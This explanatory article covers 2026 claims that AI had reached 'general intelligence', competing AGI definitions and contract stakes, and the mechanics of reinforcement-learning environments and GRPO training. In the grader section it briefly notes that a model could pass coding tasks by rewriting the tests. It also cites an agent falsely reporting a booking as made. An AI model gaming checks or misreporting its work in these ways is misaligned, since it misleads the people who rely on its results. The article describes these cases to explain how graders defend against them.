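# Claims of general intelligence in AI marketing, and how reinforcement-learning environments shape what AI systems can do

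## What do "narrow" and "general" mean for an AI system?

An AI system is narrow if it does one kind of task, and general if it does many different kinds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with human-level ability across most or all cognitive tasks, although exact definitions differ. For decades, existing systems were narrow, such as programs that only played chess, and general systems were hypothetical. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made the distinction less clear, because a single model can draft a letter, translate it and write the computer program that sends it. Developers now train these models further on large sets of practice tasks, which they call reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, and describe the results in broad terms. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived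 or was imminent, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

### Breadth and level

People often use the word "general" without distinguishing breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, from level, how well it does each of them. The two vary independently. Musser contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, with the first large language models, which were general but "barely articulate".

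*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is the standard statement of this distinction. It calls a system's level of ability "performance" and its breadth "generality", and arranges systems in a grid by the two, with examples chosen in 2023. The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

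| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online platforms where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none in 2023 |
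| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | none in 2023 |

Morris and colleagues do not count a calculator as AI, so their example of a superhuman narrow system is the chess engine Stockfish. From Level 2 upward, they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For instance, they compare its English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

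A system's general rating depends on the minimum level it reaches over most cognitive tasks, so its best results do not raise the rating. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were already "Competent" at short essays and simple coding, but only "Emerging" at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks, so their overall rating was "Emerging AGI". Those placements are now out of date. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The rule still applies, so a score like that raises the level in one subject but does not show how many others the model has mastered.

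The grid also helps clarify an old dispute over what counts as AGI. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do so many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but did not call these models AGI, because a model that can attempt code or mathematics but is not reliably correct does not perform well enough.

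Breadth is the less developed half of the scheme, with only two settings, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed graded levels of generality instead. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes five of them, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are. Morris and colleagues also do not settle which tasks a system should be tested on or what share it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people count as generally intelligent despite their uneven abilities. They concede that nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do, and they want testers to keep adding new tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes that the choice of benchmarks and any future revision of the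 levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them.

Like "general", "human-level" has no fixed definition. The grid compares systems with skilled adults, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's follow-up to the grid, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and would compare a system with the human sample on each. A system could beat nearly everyone at reasoning and fall below the median at learning. Burnell and colleagues expect such a system to struggle with at least some real-world work, and an average over the ten faculties would hide the reason.

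### How developers make a current model

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, with no skills. In pretraining, the developer runs text through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and synthetic data from other models. Much of a model's breadth plausibly comes from this stage. The training objective is narrow, but as Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article, predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world the text describes.

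Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write good responses to sample requests and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes next. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This procedure turned raw text predictors into usable assistants. In reinforcement learning generally, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

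The third stage applies the same principle to tasks whose results a computer can often check. When the check is automatic, researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, trace the present wave to OpenAI's o1, a model that learned from mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Developers have since added many other kinds of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching the company's models to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

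The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes the training sequence for one model in more detail. Cursor took an existing model, Kimi K2.5, and continued its pretraining on data made up mostly of code. It then trained the model briefly on supervised examples, followed by reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks. Cursor presents the result as a specialist. The base model was trained on a wide range of text, but the reinforcement-learning tasks all came from software work, and Cursor chose them to match what its customers do.

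### One environment, step by step

*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes "feature deletion", one of Cursor's methods for turning a software repository (a project's code and tests) into a practice task. An agent (a model that acts through tools) deletes a feature from a working codebase and keeps the rest functional. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature.

The deletion is tricky because features share code. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, automated it by running a project's tests and recording which functions each test calls. Their program follows the chain of calls from the functions central to the chosen feature, removing the code that only this feature needs and keeping whatever the tests of other features also use. They then check that the tests for the missing feature fail, that a sample of tests for other features still pass, and that all of these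 tests pass when the deleted code is put back. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Change2Task*, create similar tasks by undoing a change that the project's programmers made. They keep a task only if its target tests pass on the working code, fail when the change is undone, and pass again when it is restored.

The model receives the task as a written instruction, such as to add support for a new family of models to Transformers, a popular library for running language models. In FeatureBench, the instruction also specifies the exact name, inputs and outputs of the code to write, because the tests call the code by that name and a correct solution under another name would fail.

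The AI system also receives tools. Composer 2's tools let it read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web. FeatureBench adds a list of forbidden web addresses because the project's finished code is often available to download.

One complete attempt is called a rollout. The model opens files, finds where the rest of the program calls the missing function, writes a version, runs it, gets an error message and revises the code. A long rollout can include hundreds of tool calls. At the end, the grader scores the changed files.

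The grader in this case is a program that runs the tests and turns the result into a number, the reward. A model with permission to edit files could pass by rewriting the tests, so the procedure in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) restores the original tests before scoring. A strict grader gives a reward only if every test passes, while a lenient one gives credit for the fraction that pass. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) requires a valid environment to give the project's original code the full reward and the untouched workspace zero. The developer collects several rollouts of the same task, compares their rewards and adjusts the model's weights to favour the higher-scoring rollouts.

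Training does not directly encourage anything the grader leaves out. A researcher Barber and Denain interviewed pointed out that many solutions pass the same tests, but some are better engineered than others. Cursor therefore adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished.

Environments outside programming have the same parts. Barber and Denain describe a copy of the Airbnb website where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, the tools are clicks and typing, and the grader checks the final answer. The word "environment" can mean only the simulated surroundings, so that one copy of a spreadsheet program holds hundreds of tasks, or it can mean the whole package of task, tools and grader, as it commonly does in coding. Some graders are language models that apply a written rubric,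 and some are people. A careful grader inspects the result itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that says it has made a reservation, where the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

### From practice tasks to tests

A language model only produces output, so it needs surrounding software, called the harness, to pass it inputs, run its tools and manage its memory. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together. Burnell and colleagues compare the difficulty to concluding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people use and because developers often do not disclose how the pieces fit together. Cursor trains its model in the same harness its customers run, so that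 training matches use as closely as possible. A score from that arrangement measures the model and harness together, and the same model may do worse in an unfamiliar harness.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with graders that testers use to measure and compare systems. A training set can consist of the same material, but training uses the reward to change the model's weights, while a benchmark run only records the score. Barber and Denain found that developers use environments for both purposes and also collect successful rollouts as examples for supervised training. Zhou and colleagues selected their benchmark's 200 tasks from 3,825 environments, and suggest that their method could also supply material for training.

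This overlap makes it important to distinguish held-in tasks, which were used in training, from held-out tasks, which are used only for testing. A student who has practised on the exam paper will score well on it whether or not they understand the subject. Burnell and colleagues ask for private, held-out test sets because a system that has already seen the solutions gives little evidence of general intelligence.

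Held-out tasks can still be very similar to the training tasks. For a model that has practised restoring deleted features, a held-out task could be restoring a different feature in a familiar repository, working in a repository it has never encountered, or completing a tax return. Success on the first would be unsurprising, but completing the tax return would be evidence of much broader ability. Cursor tracked its model on a held-out set and on tasks from its own engineers' work sessions, which tested its skill at new software problems, the skill Cursor sells. In one of its safety tests for Astra, OpenAI went beyond holding out single items by taking half of the hostile prompts from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data.

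For most of what Astra can do, outsiders cannot tell whether it was trained on the task. The public training summary mentions work with experienced professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work", but it does not list the RL environments. OpenAI meanwhile advertises the model as state of the art in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The number of environments is finite, but "professional work" covers a range of tasks with no obvious limit. The training tasks may resemble so much of that work that little lies outside them, or training on some tasks may build an ability that carries over to quite different ones. What would justify selling a model trained on a finite set of tasks as able to do almost any task?

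## What have AI companies claimed about general intelligence?

OpenAI made its broadest claim for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, when its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, ended a pre-launch press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." The written announcement is more restrained. In it, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and lists dozens of test results, but uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks.

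### The September 2026 statements

Brockman qualified the phrase at the briefing. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account from the technology site The New Stack, in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and finds it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept." He guessed that in a couple of years, people asking when AGI was created would settle on "about this time", and perhaps on Astra (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

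The coverage left out some of these qualifications. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed the view to the company as a whole and linked it to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The accounts of the briefing describe a personal belief and include no definition of AGI.

Brockman had already used the phrase in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement and published the day after it. Asked whether people can keep control of AI systems that follow fewer and fewer fixed rules, he said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun. He said the model that crossed "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI's founders had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, he said, but that had not happened. He added that in the new era, safety,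 security and alignment (making a system act as people intend) have almost become the bottleneck to development.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X the weekend after the launch that "AGI has arrived", as Duprey (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and 400,000 more are on the way, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

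OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. He was speaking on the podcast *Sources*, in an episode already public on launch day. Yet Siegler noticed that Altman, like Brockman, was also inviting people to look back on this as the moment AGI arrived. Someone can consistently call a term useless and think a system meets it, but a listener could take away either message.

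### The run-up in spring and summer

Huang had already declared AGI once in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In the spring, Kantrowitz asked Brockman in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* whether he agreed with Huang. Brockman answered that he was "70-80% there". He called current models "jagged", meaning superhuman at tasks such as writing code but still struggling with some very basic things that people can do. He said that where to draw the line was, at that point, more a matter of vibe than of science.

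He then gave something close to a definition. He predicted that within the next couple of years AI would be able to do "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer", and said he would count that as AGI even though its abilities would still be uneven. His standard therefore concerns a system's weakest results, and only on work that people do at a computer. This helps explain why he moved from "70-80%" to "the AGI era" in a few months. He told Stratechery that computer use was perhaps the headline improvement in Astra and that it had "crossed the threshold" for him. For years, a model could operate a program only if a programmer had written a connector for it, and many programs had none. A model that works from the screen, keyboard and mouse can in principle use them all.

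In July, before the launch, Altman told another podcast, *Invest Like the Best*, that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model Astra replaced, was near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese report *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Placing a model near a threshold implies a definition of AGI, which he found lacking a few weeks later.

### Which of these claims can anyone test?

Test scores are the easiest claims to check. Anyone with access to the FrontierMath problems and the model can repeat the run behind OpenAI's reported result. People may still disagree about what the score means. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026) reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's records more to heavy prompt optimisation than to general intelligence.

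Even the phrase "the world's most intelligent" can be tested once someone specifies a measure. In OpenAI's own results table, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while Anthropic's competing model, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 65.7. Fable 5.1 also leads on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, by 65.0% to 57.2%. Astra leads on most of the other tests in the table, so whether the phrase is accurate depends on which tests a reader counts.

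Brockman's spring prediction is only partly specific enough to be proved wrong. It gives a rough deadline, 2028, and a subject, intellectual work at a computer, but it doesn't define "almost any" with a number or set a required success rate. The launch figures are a partial measure of progress so far. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. OpenAI gives no human score for either test, so readers cannot tell how far Astra still falls below an ordinary office worker. Brockman's remark at the briefing about how people will look back on Astra is a forecast of opinion, so a survey in 2028 could confirm it without establishing what Astra was able to do.

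Beliefs and labels are harder to test. Nobody can refute Brockman's report of what he believes, and "70-80% there" has no defined scale, though it sounds like a measurement. An "era" has no entry conditions, so the label could still be applied if Astra failed at a particular task. Huang's "AGI has arrived" is phrased as a fact, and a tester could check it if Huang said what he meant by AGI.

### Competing definitions

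Whether a model counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition used. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces OpenAI's oldest definition to the charter it published in April 2018. Information Age quotes another OpenAI definition and the standard implied by Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, defines AGI by the ability to learn.

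| Source of the definition | What counts as AGI | What evidence would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | comparisons with human workers across a representative range of paid work |
| OpenAI, alternative wording | AI systems "generally smarter than humans" | none, until someone specifies which humans and which abilities |
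| Microsoft–OpenAI agreement of 2023, as reported | systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | accounts and financial projections |
| ARC Prize Foundation | a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks, with human results for comparison |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) | a model that can take on an open-ended range of tasks without direct training on each | demonstrations of breadth, which they found in the models of 2023 |
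| Walsh (2026) | a match for all human cognitive capabilities | one ordinary human ability that the system lacks would refute the claim |

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be highly autonomous and outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which includes nursing, building and driving unless someone excludes physical jobs. Brockman's spring standard is easier to meet because it covers only computer work and requires the AI only to be able to do the tasks, not to outperform people. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials omitted one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work, which is a large gap in the evidence if the "AGI era" means that OpenAI has met its charter.

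Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objects to the charter's standard. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, so the threshold for intelligence would move with the labour market. The standard also leaves out abilities such as ethical judgement and care when they earn little. By her reasoning, if an occupation's pay collapsed because machines had taken it over, that occupation would make up less of the "economically valuable work" by which people judge the machines.

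Huang's statement fits only one row of the table comfortably. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig hold that AGI has arrived, but that it did so three years before Astra and on far fewer chips. To explain why, Agüera y Arcas suggests in Musser's article that language is "AGI-complete", so that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People who lose the ability to speak after brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, but he argues that linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated in a language model, and that the model can call on other programs where it is weak. If he is right, generality came with pretraining, and everything since has raised the level of performance.

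The ARC Prize standard would also suit Huang if Astra met it. The foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and found "meaningful progress towards generalisation" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." OpenAI reports a nearly perfect score on the test. Walsh thinks the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which is one part of human intelligence. He doubts that any single test for AGI will ever exist, because AGI is supposed to be general.

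### Objections and replies

Walsh expects testers to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at", and has offered to eat his hat if they do not. Brockman conceded much the same about earlier models in the spring, and his reply is in effect that AGI will still have such gaps when it arrives. The two may agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A single failure would refute a claim that a model matches all human capabilities, but a critic would have to show numerous or important failures to refute a claim about "almost any" task. Morris and colleagues also allowed an AGI some failures. Brockman has not said how many gaps would be too many, which is the weak point in his position.

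Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, would attribute the gaps to how the models learn. For decades he has argued that neural networks do well on cases close to their training data and become unreliable further away. Brockman, by contrast, told Stratechery that he sees improved generalisation in Astra. During 2026, OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions, called skills, to show their models the right way to do things at the company. He said a number of these now make Astra's results worse, because the model finds better approaches by itself. This is an anecdote about OpenAI's own working methods, which are probably among the kinds of work its training covers best, while Marcus's argument is about tasks much further from the training data.

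Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer the simplest query. He would expect it to be more compact than a person, to have read less and to learn better. OpenAI's announcement quotes a favourable assessment of Astra's efficiency from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who says it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the test's levels. Kamradt is counting the steps a trained model takes to solve an unfamiliar problem, not the data and computing power used beforehand, which are what Bach objects to, so Astra can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The resources used in training are central if AGI is defined as efficient learning, but a company that wants work done will care about them only as an expense.

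Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field when most of his colleagues considered it foolish, has used Astra and finds that it does nothing he could not do on his own. He values its speed but finds that it lacks a creative spark. Speed counts in Astra's favour by the charter's standard, since doing the same work in less time is more productive. OpenAI's mathematical results are better evidence of creativity than its marketing. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240. OpenAI says Astra helped to reduce it to 186 and also improved a term in another result about primes that had stood unchanged for more than 80 years. These results are new, but they come from a subject where proofs can be checked, and they don't show how inventive the model is elsewhere.

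Stratechery's interviewer raised another objection, suggesting that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training, whereas today's models mostly remember by writing things down. Brockman considers this an engineering detail. He thinks the system needs to learn from its user and adapt, and that notes have gone "unreasonably far" towards this. At the launch, OpenAI added an experimental feature to its coding product, Codex, that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work once a task outgrows the amount of text it can handle at one time. Such notes let a model recall why an earlier fix failed, but Brockman did not address whether they can also give it a skill it never had.

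Johnson is more sceptical than any of these. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough for anyone to judge. This counts against a flat denial as much as against Huang's flat assertion, but it matters more for the companies because they ask customers and investors to act on the word.

### What the word has been worth

For several years, a declaration of AGI would have had contractual consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies", and under a clause in their agreement Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's definition was too vague for a contract. Willison quotes a December 2024 report, based on documents OpenAI gave investors, that the companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI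 would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion, so even a narrow system could have qualified if it made enough money.

OpenAI (2025) announced revised terms with Microsoft on October 28, 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would end in 2030 even without verification. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to object, which is presumably why they wanted an independent panel.

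Those terms lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published an amended agreement under which it pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, as does The Decoder in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and Brockman's answer at the September briefing is consistent with this. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March 2026, a panel would have reviewed the declaration and large payments would have been in question. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting the Microsoft contract. Microsoft's incentives have also changed. It held roughly 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, and as a shareholder it benefits from anything that makes the company look more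 valuable.

Some of Amazon's investment in OpenAI may still depend on a milestone. In February 2026 the news site The Information reported that Amazon planned to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and $35 billion more if OpenAI reached AGI or went public, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Amazon's later filings partly confirm this. GeekWire found that they list two events that would oblige Amazon to buy its remaining shares: a stock-market listing and a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition Amazon has blacked out. Altman has denied the reported trigger, according to Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice*. The public therefore cannot tell whether the hidden milestone relates to AGI, or whether Astra has met it.

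The word is also used less formally, as marketing. The Next Web, in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, points out that Astra arrived ahead of a planned stock-market listing, while cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on the valuations of American developers. A company that says it has reached AGI is easier to distinguish from cheaper rivals than one whose model scores a few points higher. Brockman also used the word to describe a product when he told Kantrowitz in the spring that ChatGPT would become "your personal AGI", an assistant that knows its user's goals and history. Huang has a financial interest in OpenAI, since Nvidia sells it chips and, according to Reuters, also planned to invest $30 billion in it. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to give more weight to results that outsiders can repeat than to what either man believes.

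### From AGI to "superintelligence"

By late October, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX had begun to say "superintelligence" instead of "AI" on their third-quarter earnings calls, according to *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as 'superintelligence'*, an opinion piece in Tom's Guide. The piece argues that people should see evidence before accepting the new term. Cheeky Pint (2026) also used the word in the title of an interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*.

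The AGI pioneers of the 1990s, Musser writes, already expected machines to pass the human level and become superintelligent, because they saw nothing special about that level. Agüera y Arcas now finds that many people who say "AGI" mean superintelligence, so an audience may hear the stronger claim even when a speaker intends the weaker one. A company that switches from "AGI" to "superintelligence" claims a higher level of ability for its system but doesn't specify how broad that ability is. If it means superintelligence in the general sense, it needs evidence of the same wide range of abilities as it would for AGI, at a higher standard on each.

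In the spring, Brockman attributed that range to how models are trained. He told Kantrowitz that developers had become very good at training models "on tasks that could be measured" and had made progress on more open-ended problems by finding ways to grade more of them.

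## How does training on a set of environments change a model?

Training a model on measurable tasks changes the same weights it uses for everything else, so its performance on other tasks can improve or worsen. The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows what each measured task contributes to training and what happens to tasks left out.

### What the developer maximises

Suppose a developer has n environments. Let θ stand for the model's weights, and let J₁(θ) be the average reward that a model with those weights earns in environment 1. The developer adjusts θ to increase a weighted sum of these averages:

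J(θ) = w₁J₁(θ) + w₂J₂(θ) + … + wₙJₙ(θ)

The numbers w₁ to wₙ set how much each environment counts. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version in which all environments count equally and the model loses some reward for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

To increase J, the developer needs its gradient, ∇J, which lists, for each weight in the network, how fast J rises as that weight increases. The developer cannot get the gradient directly from the grader, because the grader may be a program that runs some tests and returns 0 or 1, and such a program cannot be differentiated.

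The policy gradient gets around this problem. ("Policy" is the field's word for the rule by which a model chooses its actions.) The weights do not affect the reward for a given rollout, only the probability that the model produces that rollout. The developer can therefore estimate the gradient by sampling rollouts and averaging:

∇J(θ) = average of [reward × ∇ log π(rollout)]

Here π(rollout) is the probability of the rollout under the current weights, and ∇ log π(rollout) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability fastest. A rollout with a reward of 1 pulls the weights in its own direction, and a rollout with a reward of 0 has no effect. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write the same formula for agents by adding up one such term for each action in the rollout. The developer then takes a small step:

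new θ = old θ + α∇J(θ)

The learning rate, α, is a small number that controls the size of the step. After each step, the developer samples new rollouts from the updated model and repeats the calculation.

### Scoring rollouts against each other

The basic formula gives noisy estimates, because a handful of rollouts may happen to go well or badly. Older methods reduce the noise by training a second network to predict the reward. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each rollout with others on the same task:

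score = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a coding task eight times and passes the tests twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The scores always add up to zero. They replace the rewards in the policy gradient, so the update makes the two successful rollouts more probable and the six failures less probable. If only one rollout had succeeded, it would have scored about +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when successes are rarer.

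In this version of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same score. If the model wrote a useless function before passing the tests, the update reinforces that function too. Over many rollouts these errors should largely cancel out, since the useless function will also appear in failures. The problem grows with the length of the task. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Nathan Lambert worries that training on rollouts of millions of tokens with a single reward at the end could alter many intermediate steps in ways that are hard to detect.

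If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight succeed. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt will produce at least one success in a group of eight 57% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it will do so less than 1% of the time. A larger group helps only a little. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question in DeepSeekMath, and a group that size would include a success about 6% of the time if the chance per attempt were 0.1%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that, as a result, the problems that most require new ways of reasoning provide no signal. To train on them, a developer has to make them easier, give partial credit, or first train the model on simpler versions.

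*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using GRPO to train a pretrained model with no supervised examples. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. Over 10,400 steps, this came to about 5.3 million rollouts. The rewards came from simple rules that checked the answer and its format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

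With several environments, groups of rollouts that contribute nothing also distort the weighted sum. Ramesh and colleagues trained models on a mixture of Countdown, an arithmetic game, and two kinds of logic and pattern puzzle. The environments were weighted equally, but they differed in how often all the rollouts in a group earned the same reward and so contributed nothing. Countdown dominated the training while the harder puzzles lagged. A method that shifts training towards tasks where the model is weak or has stopped improving raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over standard GRPO. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks also produce much larger gradients than others and so change the model's weights more, yet the model does not necessarily improve more on them. An outsider therefore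 could not tell what the training emphasised from a list of the model's environments alone.

### Why the gains follow the training set

A task that is missing from the set has no term in J, so the updates are not calculated to improve or preserve the model's performance on it. That performance changes only because training on the other tasks changes weights it depends on.

For a single small step, calculus gives the size of this side effect. Call the average reward on the missing task Jᵤ. Then, to a first approximation:

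change in Jᵤ = α × (∇Jᵤ · ∇J)

The dot means the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It is positive if the two tasks mostly require the weights to move in the same directions, negative if they mostly require opposite movements, and zero if the movements that affect one task have no effect on the other.

Suppose a toy model has two weights and a learning rate of 0.01. The developer trains it on coding, where the gradient is (2, 1), so one step raises the average coding reward by 0.01 × (2×2 + 1×1) = 0.05. The step's effect on preparing tax returns, which the model isn't trained to do, depends on the gradient for that task.

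| Gradient for tax returns | Dot product with coding | Change in the tax reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | +0.03 |
| (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 | −0.01 |

The first row might describe a habit that both jobs reward, such as checking a total before reporting it. The last row might describe a habit that only coding rewards, such as retrying until an error message disappears.

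Now suppose the last row is correct and the developer adds tax returns to the training set, with each task counting for half. The training gradient becomes the average of (2, 1) and (−1, 1), which is (0.5, 1). One step now raises the coding reward by 0.02 and the tax reward by 0.005. The tax reward rises instead of falling, but coding improves less than half as fast as before. Adding an environment usually slows progress on other tasks, at least when the tasks conflict.

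Real models have billions of weights, and the formula holds only for one small step. Both gradients change as training proceeds, so a task that benefits at first can suffer later. The formula is also hard to use for prediction. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), which studies other kinds of machine learning, reports that similarity between gradients predicts fairly well whether two tasks benefit from joint training (a correlation of 0.71). But it argues that the comparison is reliable only when both tasks share training examples, such as the same molecules measured for two properties. A task about a bug report and a task about a tax return have no examples in common, so developers mostly have to train the model and then test it.

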